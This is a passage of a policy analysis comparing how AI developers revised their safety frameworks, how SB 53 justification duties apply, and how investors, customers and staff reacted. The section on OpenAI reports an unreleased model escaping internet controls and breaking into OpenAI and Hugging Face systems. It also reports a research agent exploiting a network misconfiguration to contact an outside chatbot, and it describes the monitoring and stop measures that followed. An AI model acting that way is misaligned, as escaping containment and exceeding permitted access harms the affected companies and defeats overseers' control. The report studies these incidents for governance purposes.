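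Karnofsky, who led the revision, had anticipated the charge in his post. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have taken the policy as an unbreakable promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

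Anthropic changed the text before it faced a pause under the higher levels, much as Larkfield amended its framework before releasing its model, so a lawyer would probably find no breach. But a warning in a policy document doesn't cancel what employees told people in conversation, and those conversations may have influenced where people worked or whom they trusted.

The 14,000 words of justification mostly address whether the decision was right. A reader could agree with all of it and still trust Anthropic's next promise less, including its new promise to grade its own progress. In the earlier model, a persuasive reason removes a share m of the cost of loosening. This case suggests that m should depend on the complaint, because reasons can do a lot to reassure people who think the decision is dangerous but much less for people who relied on the company to keep its commitment.

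### What changed after the criticism

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. It published redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.3 and kept the older texts online. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently the latest version, describes all four revisions.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Mostly clarification |
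| 3.2, 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3, 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Stronger in one respect, weaker in another |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrower threshold for AI research, fewer staff guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports, and a duty to disclose redactions | Mixed |

None of these versions restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1 came closest, and it is the only revision that Anthropic attributed to outside comments on version 3.0. Readers had pointed out that the language on pausing could be clearer, so Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The company said that this addition did not significantly change the policy's substance. In version 3.4, the passage says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models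 safer.

The other changes tightened some commitments and loosened others. Giving the trust a say over reviewers makes it harder for management to choose friendly ones. But version 3.0 had promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and less than five months later version 3.4 reduced that guarantee to a minimum of 200 employees. Anthropic said that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

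At least one small loosening is hard to detect from the changelog. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic only had to solicit internal feedback. The changelog entry for version 3.1 mentions a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback, but not that the reviewers no longer need to be separate.

The changes to the AI research threshold may matter more. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic later specified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both clarifications ruled out readings under which the company would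 have crossed the threshold sooner. However, the new definition makes the threshold easier to meet in one way, because it also counts an acceleration that Anthropic only expects.

Anthropic used that part of the definition in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. It did not think that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had crossed the threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have needed at least ASL-4 security. The two thresholds are worded differently, and the old rule might not have applied until such a model existed. Still, less than nine months after Anthropic removed the pause commitment, it was approaching the kind of situation the commitment was written for.

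Three weeks later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company planned to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on improving future ones.

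Anthropic was now voluntarily doing something close to what it had stopped promising to do. This weakens the fear that it dropped the commitment because it would never slow down. It also weakens the company's case for dropping the commitment, since a unilateral delay turned out to be possible. Amodei would probably answer that six weeks is very different from an indefinite halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay, so it could have ended the delay at any time.

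There is little evidence that criticism of version 3.0 caused the delay. In September, Amodei (2026) had called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and one of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. The criticism may have contributed, but only internal records could show how much.

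### Why the case tests SB 53 only indirectly

As Anthropic understands SB 53, the justification duty did not apply to version 3.0 of the RSP, because its document for that law is the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the voluntary RSP.

If the duty had applied, Anthropic would have met it easily. It published the new RSP and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, and SB 53 would have allowed it another 30 days. Anthropic's own rules already require it to publish a revised RSP by the date it takes effect. Even if the duty didn't apply, the statute's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk probably covered the announcement, because the ban isn't limited to the compliance framework.

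The Frontier Compliance Framework is better evidence of what the legal duty to justify changes produces. When Anthropic revised the framework's risk tiers in March 2026, it gave its reason in one changelog sentence about "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Weeks earlier, the company had written more than 14,000 words about a policy that no law required it to justify.

The obvious explanation is that far more people cared about the RSP. A complete rewrite also needs more explanation than new risk tiers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Version 3.3 of the RSP, which changed a single threshold, is a closer match. In its changelog, Anthropic wrote only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern", which is about as uninformative as the entry in the compliance framework.

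The RSP's redline shows how the weapons threshold changed. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The new one covers models that could replace scarce experts in making weapons at least as harmful as COVID-19. A model therefore has to provide more help to meet the new threshold, but the weapon can be less destructive. Anthropic's August Risk Report also has a subsection on the change. Readers can't make the same comparison for the March change to the compliance framework, because Anthropic removed the earlier texts.

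### What one case can show about deterrence

Managers at Anthropic knew that the revision would be unpopular. Karnofsky wrote on the day of its release that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. This is unusually direct evidence, since most studies of deterrence have to infer what decision makers expected. The prospect of having to defend this loosening in public did not deter Anthropic from making it.

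The removal doesn't show that the prospect of having to justify it publicly had no effect. Anthropic might have added the Risk Reports and external review partly because it expected criticism, and it might have kept the conditional promises to delay for the same reason. An earlier draft might have been looser. The board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the trust, so its papers could show whether expected criticism changed the policy, but outsiders haven't seen them.

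The case is also a poor guide to less famous commitments. Journalists would have noticed the end of the pause commitment even if Anthropic had said nothing, so a legal duty to publish reasons could hardly have made it more visible. Such a duty could make the most difference to changes that few people would otherwise notice, such as the loss of the separate reviewers.

Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company that drops a well-known safeguard should find it harder to hire. But Amodei has an interest in presenting safety as a competitive advantage, and he gives examples only of what a company gains by adopting a practice. Evidence that Anthropic lost recruits or staff because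 it removed the pause commitment would be much more informative about deterrence.

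## How other developers explained or did not explain their revisions

No other developer in Zhu's collection wrote nearly as much about a revision as Anthropic did about RSP 3.0. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta explained their revisions in accounts of 358 to 1,971 words, and Zhu found no account from xAI. The wording these companies changed helps show which loosenings a developer is willing to explain.

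### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, eight months before SB 53 took effect, so it could choose what to explain. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and "stronger requirements" for reducing them. But Zhu compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had loosened 30 of the 41 original commitments, strengthened two, left nine materially unchanged and added ten new ones.

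OpenAI announced the best-known loosening, a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. The framework's changelog also lists the clause, as the eleventh of twelve items.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. AiNews called this clause one of the most consequential additions. Fortune also reported that safety experts disagreed about the changes, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily.

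The changelog leaves out other loosenings. The first version said OpenAI would "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases", so that outsiders could test its models more deeply. Version 2 makes outside evaluation discretionary, and Zhu found that none of the changelog's twelve items mentions the change. The changelog also doesn't mention a new footnote, which says that models derived from one below the "High" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, even if OpenAI has trained them further.

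The press therefore covered a loosening that OpenAI had pointed out, while readers had to compare the two versions to find the others. The theory of a justification duty would predict this, since disclosure made criticism easier. But a clause about matching careless rivals is also more newsworthy than a footnote about derived models, and might have attracted attention however OpenAI had published it.

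### Google DeepMind's two revisions

Google DeepMind similarly loosened its framework five months later, but was less candid about it. Version 3.0 added a provision that lets the company consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what competitors' models already pose, when deciding whether to deploy it. Zhu counts this as a loosening. The announcement did not plainly identify this or any other loosening in the revision.

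Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for models that speed up AI research, from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". The old text gave outsiders a number and a baseline to argue from, although doubling was only an example.

Google DeepMind also changed its commitment on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It had said it "will" update them through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It now says it "may" update them if it considers this necessary.

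By contrast, Version 3.1, published in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, added 11 and loosened six. Its changelog had the lowest strict silence rate of the eight revisions with an account, mainly because the company had more favorable changes to report. In the changelog, the company plainly announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six loosenings.

In early 2026, outsiders criticized Google over its compliance with version 3.0 of its framework, in which it promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Gallagher reports that Google first told The Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further evaluations. A week later,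 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had already been running on that model.

Version 3.1 appeared two months after this dispute, but the timing alone can't show that criticism led Google DeepMind to strengthen its commitments.

### Meta's new rule for high-risk models

Meta's changelog describes its best-known loosening in one line: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" This entry could satisfy Zhu's proposed duty to list changes, but it includes no reason for the change, so it could fall short of SB 53's duty to justify changes unless Meta gave its reasons elsewhere.

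The line also overstates the change. Meta's 2025 framework said the company would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. But it also included an instruction to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", which suggests that Meta could release the model once it had done so.

Under the April 2026 framework, Meta may deploy such a model if it has put safeguards in place and validated that they reduce the risk to a moderate level. It must also have "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. The new text replaces a clear prohibition with conditional permission, but it specifies more of the evidence Meta needs before release. Zhu therefore recorded the change as mixed, which counts as a loosening.

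By describing a mixed change this bluntly, Meta gave critics an easy quotation that a vaguer line would have denied them.

Meta had been less open a year earlier. In March 2025 it replaced the file containing its first framework without changing the version label or publicly explaining the change. The original covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The replacement dropped the words "match or", so a model that only matched those capabilities was no longer covered.

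Meta could exempt a model from every commitment in the document at once by narrowing the scope. Zhu found the edit, which came before SB 53, by comparing the files.

### xAI's missing explanation

xAI's framework used to contain one of the few numerical limits on release in the industry. The December 2025 version made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of how often a model lies. The June 2026 version replaced this with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for each risk, including a margin of security. The new wording resembles that of the EU Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed. It covers more risks than the old limit, but the replacement passage doesn't say what test result would prevent a release.

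That was one of 44 material changes in the June revision: 24 loosenings, ten strengthenings and ten additions. Zhu searched for a changelog, version history, post or statement about the revision and found none by September 2026, more than 30 days after the new text appeared. This finding alone doesn't establish a breach of SB 53. xAI may have published a justification later or somewhere Zhu did not look, and whether SB 53 required one depends on whether xAI was a large developer under the statute and whether the modification was material.

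xAI had previously given a reason for not applying the limit. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing it in August 2025, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model that scored 71.9 percent on MASK. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replied that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

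Gallagher could rebut the excuse because it was specific. xAI later removed the limit without stating a reason, so critics had none to rebut. But xAI also passed up the chance to persuade anyone that the new criteria were better, which they may be if it applies them strictly.

### How OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI research model evaded the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

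A second warning involved Astra, a model that OpenAI said had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the existing framework required. At least one commitment that survived the 2025 revision therefore affected what the company did, even when complying meant slowing a model's development.

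OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described much stricter practices:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold.
- It required stronger barriers between research systems and the internet.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity being watched.

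OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as its reasons. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company stressed the measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in. The August statement doesn't mention criticism of the 2025 framework. A serious incident and an alarming test result explain the timing much better than objections to wording that was by then 16 months old.

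Most of the tightening took place outside the framework. In August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Axios reported that a rewrite was under way. But when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also said that the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

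In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says OpenAI strengthened its requirements in response to the July incident. A model must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

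Because SB 53's duties apply to the published framework, OpenAI might not have to justify abandoning a safeguard it described only in a blog post.

An incident in September shows how this could matter. A research agent exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the August statement, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. If this alert had that priority, the response fell well short of OpenAI's standard. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more layers of blocking.

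In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document written for regulators and another, the Preparedness Framework, containing voluntary commitments. Loosening the voluntary commitments might not trigger the duty to publish a justification.

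It is also unclear who was responsible for carrying out the older policy that summer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a claim OpenAI disputes.

One of the new measures partly reverses a loosening from 2025, when OpenAI quietly removed its promise to keep giving outsiders substantial access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would again get such access, to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. But OpenAI describes the four groups as pilot assessors, and it can end a pilot more easily than a standing commitment.

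### Whether fuller explanations go with milder loosening

The revisions discussed here and in Anthropic's case suggest that developers that explained themselves more fully loosened their commitments more. If having to explain a loosening discouraged large ones, we might expect the reverse. The figures in this table come from Zhu or are calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Revision | Words in the developer's account | Loosenings among changes to existing commitments | Loosenings plainly announced |
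|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 1,971 | 30 of 32 | 11 of 30 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 863 | 17 of 23 | 0 of 17 |
| Anthropic RSP 3.0, February 2026 | 14,274 | 56 of 60 | 13 of 56 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 1,353 | 11 of 24 | 5 of 11 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 358 | 6 of 16 | 0 of 6 |
| xAI, June 2026 | None found | 24 of 34 | Not applicable |

Among the eight revisions with an account, those with a larger share of loosenings tended to have longer accounts. The rank correlation is 0.67. With eight revisions, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance between 5 and 10 percent of the time. Counting xAI's four unexplained revisions as having accounts of zero words reduces the correlation to about 0.40.

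The most likely reason for the pattern is that a company that loosens its commitments substantially has more to explain. Word count is also a crude measure of explanation. Meta's single line about high-risk models was more informative than many longer passages elsewhere.

Developers that explained their revisions more fully also seem to have drawn stronger criticism, but the evidence for this is even weaker. Anthropic published the longest account, and specialists objected to it in detail. OpenAI's openly stated clause about rivals made the news. However, both companies were already famous, and Anthropic had removed the best-known commitment in the field. Critics also had several months longer to study Anthropic's revision than xAI's.

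OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer the closest comparison, because in 2025 both allowed themselves to consider what competitors had released, but only OpenAI said so plainly. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's provision concerned relaxing its safeguards, while Google DeepMind's concerned how it judges risk when deciding whether to deploy. A researcher could count the articles, expert comments and customer inquiries that followed each revision, but two cases could not separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the wording or the company's reputation.

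The revisions are an even weaker test of the legal duty. If Anthropic is right that SB 53 did not cover RSP 3.0, the duty applied to at most three of the six revisions: Meta's, xAI's and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

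## How investors and customers have responded to loosened commitments

Anthropic's valuation and revenue both rose steeply after it dropped its pause commitment. That commitment was the best-known promise in any safety framework, so if investors or customers penalise loosening, the effect should be easiest to see in Anthropic's finances. Investors and customers did not leave en masse, but growth that fast could hide a substantial loss of investment or business.

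### Anthropic's valuation and revenue

Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in September 2025, when the commitment was in force, and at $380 billion when it removed the commitment on 24 February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports both figures and points out the sequence, but does not claim that the valuation caused the removal. A private funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion.

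Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June and filed the public version on 26 October. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, although American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

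| Date | Event | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Pause commitment in force | $183 billion |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 removes the commitment | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Private funding round | $965 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic prices its shares | About $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November 2026 | First day of trading | About $1.75 trillion, calculated from the closing price |

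Revenue followed a similar path. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the amended prospectus of 2 November, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, compared with $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total leaves $4.7 billion for the first. RSP 3.0 took effect five weeks before the end of the first quarter. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the loosening, and grew another 47 percent in the third.

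Existing customers also spent far more. Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900 percent as of 30 September, which usually means that a group of customers now pays about nine times what the same group paid a year earlier. But this measure doesn't show how many customers left. If ten customers each paid $10 a year ago, and one has left while the other nine now pay $100 each, retention is still 900 percent.

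### Why growth does not show that loosening was free

In the earlier model, C is the difference between what a developer earns after loosening a commitment and what it would have earned otherwise. Published accounts don't show this difference because they report only actual earnings. Suppose Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been 5 percent higher if it had kept the pause commitment. Revenue would then have grown by 54 percent instead of 47, and the loosening would have cost the company almost $850 million in one quarter, about 850 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

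To estimate such a loss, a researcher would need a similar developer that had kept its pause commitment. If the Future of Life Institute's reviewers are right that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped similar pledges, no such developer exists.

Other events affected sales in the same months. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute could have cost Anthropic government business but could also have attracted customers who admired its position. Anthropic also released several new models, and demand for them probably affected revenue more than the wording of a safety policy did.

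Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives ordinary explanations for the slower growth in the third quarter, which could otherwise look like a delayed penalty for loosened commitments. Customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some people thought demand was seasonally weak. He also mentions problems with data retention for Anthropic's Fable model.

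That last explanation might mean that a safety precaution reduced Anthropic's sales. In April, Anthropic said it had completed an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. If it kept more of Fable's data to detect misuse, customers who objected were objecting to a safety measure.

Investors may also have welcomed the loosening. Anyone who cared only about returns could have seen a promise to stop training as a liability, and removing it could have raised the developer's valuation.

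### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, presents the company's unusual structure as part of its commitment to safety. Its risk warnings run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But length is weak evidence of candour, because companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

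Most of these warnings describe things that could happen, but a few describe things that already have. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes examples from the filing. Anthropic warned that AI systems "could" take harmful actions on their own, and acknowledged that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Neither statement gives a figure for the cost or shows that a change to the RSP lost the company any money.

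Anthropic told investors that the risks it listed could harm its "reputation and brand", and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the list includes damage to Amodei's personal reputation. The company evidently thinks that public opinion can affect its business. A developer that believes this has a reason to avoid loosening commitments when doing so would be unpopular, but the warning doesn't show whether Anthropic has ever abandoned a change for that reason.

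Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the company as telling investors that it would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but that any wider slowdown would have to include the whole industry. It also told them that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic had made much the same argument about competitors when it removed the pause commitment. An investor who accepts that argument should expect strict unilateral commitments to reduce the value of the company's shares.

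Anthropic's spending plans make delays more expensive too. Rijo reports that the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has to pay for these whether or not an AI model is ready for release. These obligations raise G, the term in the earlier model for the gain from loosening a safety commitment that would hold back a release.

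However, selling shares to the public gives new people a reason to read the RSP. The 2 November version of the prospectus included a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Investors can sue over a materially misleading prospectus, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. American courts have let investors sue companies, including Alphabet and Facebook, for describing a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred.

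A publicly traded developer that advertised a safeguard and then secretly stopped using it could therefore face claims from its shareholders as well as the state. An openly announced loosening would be much harder to sue over. As with SB 53, a company's safest legal course is to warn early that any commitment may change.

### The New York City Comptroller's letter

The most prominent investor to object to Anthropic's share offering was New York City's Comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds. In a letter to Amodei on 14 October 2026, he asked Anthropic to pause the offering until it had fully and transparently addressed concerns the company itself had raised about AI safety, governance and development. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*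 describes the concerns as governance, safety and the pace of development.

These are broad complaints about the company and its technology, so the letter is not evidence that an investor tried to penalise the February loosening. Levine seems to have relied more on Anthropic's recent warnings. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) notes that Amodei had himself called for the industry to slow down. The letter is still relevant to a justification duty because it shows how an investor can use a company's public statements against it.

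Levine also warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could lower the share price, according to another Chinese report, 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026). An investor who cares only about returns could object to a loosening for this reason. But the effect on the price might be small. Suppose a loosening adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an incident that would halve Anthropic's value. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the expected loss to shareholders is $750 million, or only 0.05 percent of the company's value. The share price also doesn't include the harm to people who own no shares.

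Anthropic had contacted Levine by 16 October, but no outcome had been reported (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026)). On 15 October, the company had announced that METR would get the same level of access as Anthropic employees. Despite the timing, this is poor evidence that the letter worked, because 金融界 describes the arrangement as a first step towards commitments on outside auditing that dated from September.

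On 2 November Levine repeated his warnings and added that the offering would weaken shareholders' rights, as the Emirati newspaper البيان reported in *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading 17 days later.

Levine had little financial leverage. The pension funds managed $330 billion, but the city's existing stake in Anthropic was worth less than $10 million. If the funds had withheld a planned investment of 1 percent of their assets, the offering would have lost $3.3 billion, about 4 percent of what Anthropic raised. Demand was strong enough to push the price above the planned range, so other buyers would probably have taken those shares. A coalition of large funds might have had more influence.

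### Voting against a loosening

Shareholders who dislike a decision can try to outvote management instead of selling, but at Anthropic they can't win most such votes without the founders. According to the prospectus, a single special share gives a company organised by the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Other investors therefore have little power to loosen or tighten the RSP by vote, and the decision stays with the people who approved the February revision.

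PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, treated Anthropic's governance as an open question before the prospectus came out. It scored the company's governance 8.0 but thought the score could fall as low as 5.5. The uncertainties it listed were whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. Both concern who runs the company, and an investor could settle them without reading the RSP.

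Founders also hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, though not at Microsoft. Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, has filed proposals at all three companies asking for reports on misinformation from generative AI, and none won a majority. Even a large vote for one of them would be weak evidence of how investors view changes to safety frameworks, because a shareholder can want a report on misinformation without minding that the company has relaxed a threshold for biological weapons.

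### What share prices could reveal

Share prices offer a more direct way to measure investors' reactions. An event study estimates how a company's shares would have moved on the day of an announcement if nothing had happened, and compares this with how they did move. The estimate usually comes from the shares' past relationship with the market:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

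Here β is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their average return on a day when the market doesn't move. Suppose Larkfield is a listed company with an α of zero and a β of 1.5. On the day it announces that outside testing is now optional, the market rises by 1 percent, so Larkfield's shares would be expected to rise by 1.5 percent. If they fall by 0.5 percent instead, the abnormal return, which is the difference between the actual and expected returns, is −2 percent. For a company worth $200 billion, that is a shortfall of $4 billion from its expected value.

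Researchers have used event studies to examine dropped climate targets, but no one appears to have published one on revisions to AI safety frameworks. Most publicly traded developers would also be hard to study this way. If Larkfield were a division that made up 10 percent of a conglomerate's value, the same 2 percent loss would lower the parent's share price by only 0.2 percent. A large company's share price might easily move by 1.5 percent a day for reasons unrelated to the overall market. A researcher would then need more than 200 separate revisions to distinguish an average loss of 0.2 percent from chance, and Zhu found only 19 across all developers.

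Google, Microsoft and Meta all have this problem. xAI's parent, SpaceX, is also a conglomerate. It went public in June 2026, the same month as xAI's largest revision, so its shares had almost no trading history for comparison. Unannounced changes are even harder to study because investors can't react to a change they haven't noticed, and researchers may not know when anyone noticed it.

A clear result would also need careful interpretation, because the share price reflects both the gain and the cost of loosening a commitment. If investors expect Larkfield to earn $6 billion from earlier releases and lose $4 billion in business from angry customers, its value should rise by $2 billion. A researcher who saw only the rise might conclude that nobody had penalised the company. Managers presumably loosen commitments when they expect the gain to exceed the cost, so the average share-price reaction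 could be positive even if the penalties were substantial.

Anthropic is now a better subject than any of these conglomerates because almost all of its business is AI. The next major revision of its safety commitments could provide the first useful test, once its shares have traded for several months. Amodei disclosed the six-week training delay soon after the listing, and the market's reaction could give a rough idea of what investors think a precaution costs. Even before the listing, people were betting on Anthropic's value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz estimates from these markets that the company's value fell by about 4 percent on the disappointing third-quarter revenue, so a loosening that seriously worried investors might also cause a visible drop.

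### Whether customers read safety frameworks

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. In the year to 30 September, more than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million, and about 250 brought in over $10 million. Companies that spend this much can afford to have someone read a safety framework. They could also write a contract that requires notice of any loosening or lets them leave if Anthropic removes a particular safeguard.

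There is no good public evidence that customers respond when a developer loosens its safety commitments. No survey of corporate buyers or procurement rule seems to show that customers compare versions of a developer's safety framework before they renew a contract. Large buyers commonly ask suppliers about security and privacy, where a failure would hurt the buyers directly, but the safeguards in a safety framework mostly protect other people.

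In the best-documented case of a major customer trying to penalise Anthropic, the Pentagon objected that the company's limits on military use were too strict. Those limits are separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a defence ministry is not a typical buyer. But the dispute shows that customers can push a developer towards looser commitments as well as stricter ones.

Researchers could run a fairly cheap survey asking people who buy AI systems whether they knew about a specific revision, such as the end of Anthropic's pause commitment, and whether it had affected a purchase. General questions about whether safety matters would be much less useful, since almost everyone would agree that it does.

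### Staff

No one seems to have publicly attributed a resignation to RSP 3.0, though some who objected to the revision may have left without saying why. Employees also had a strong financial reason to stay, since Anthropic's valuation almost quadrupled between the loosening and the share offering. Anthropic could check whether departures from its safety teams rose more after February than departures from other teams, but outsiders don't have those figures.

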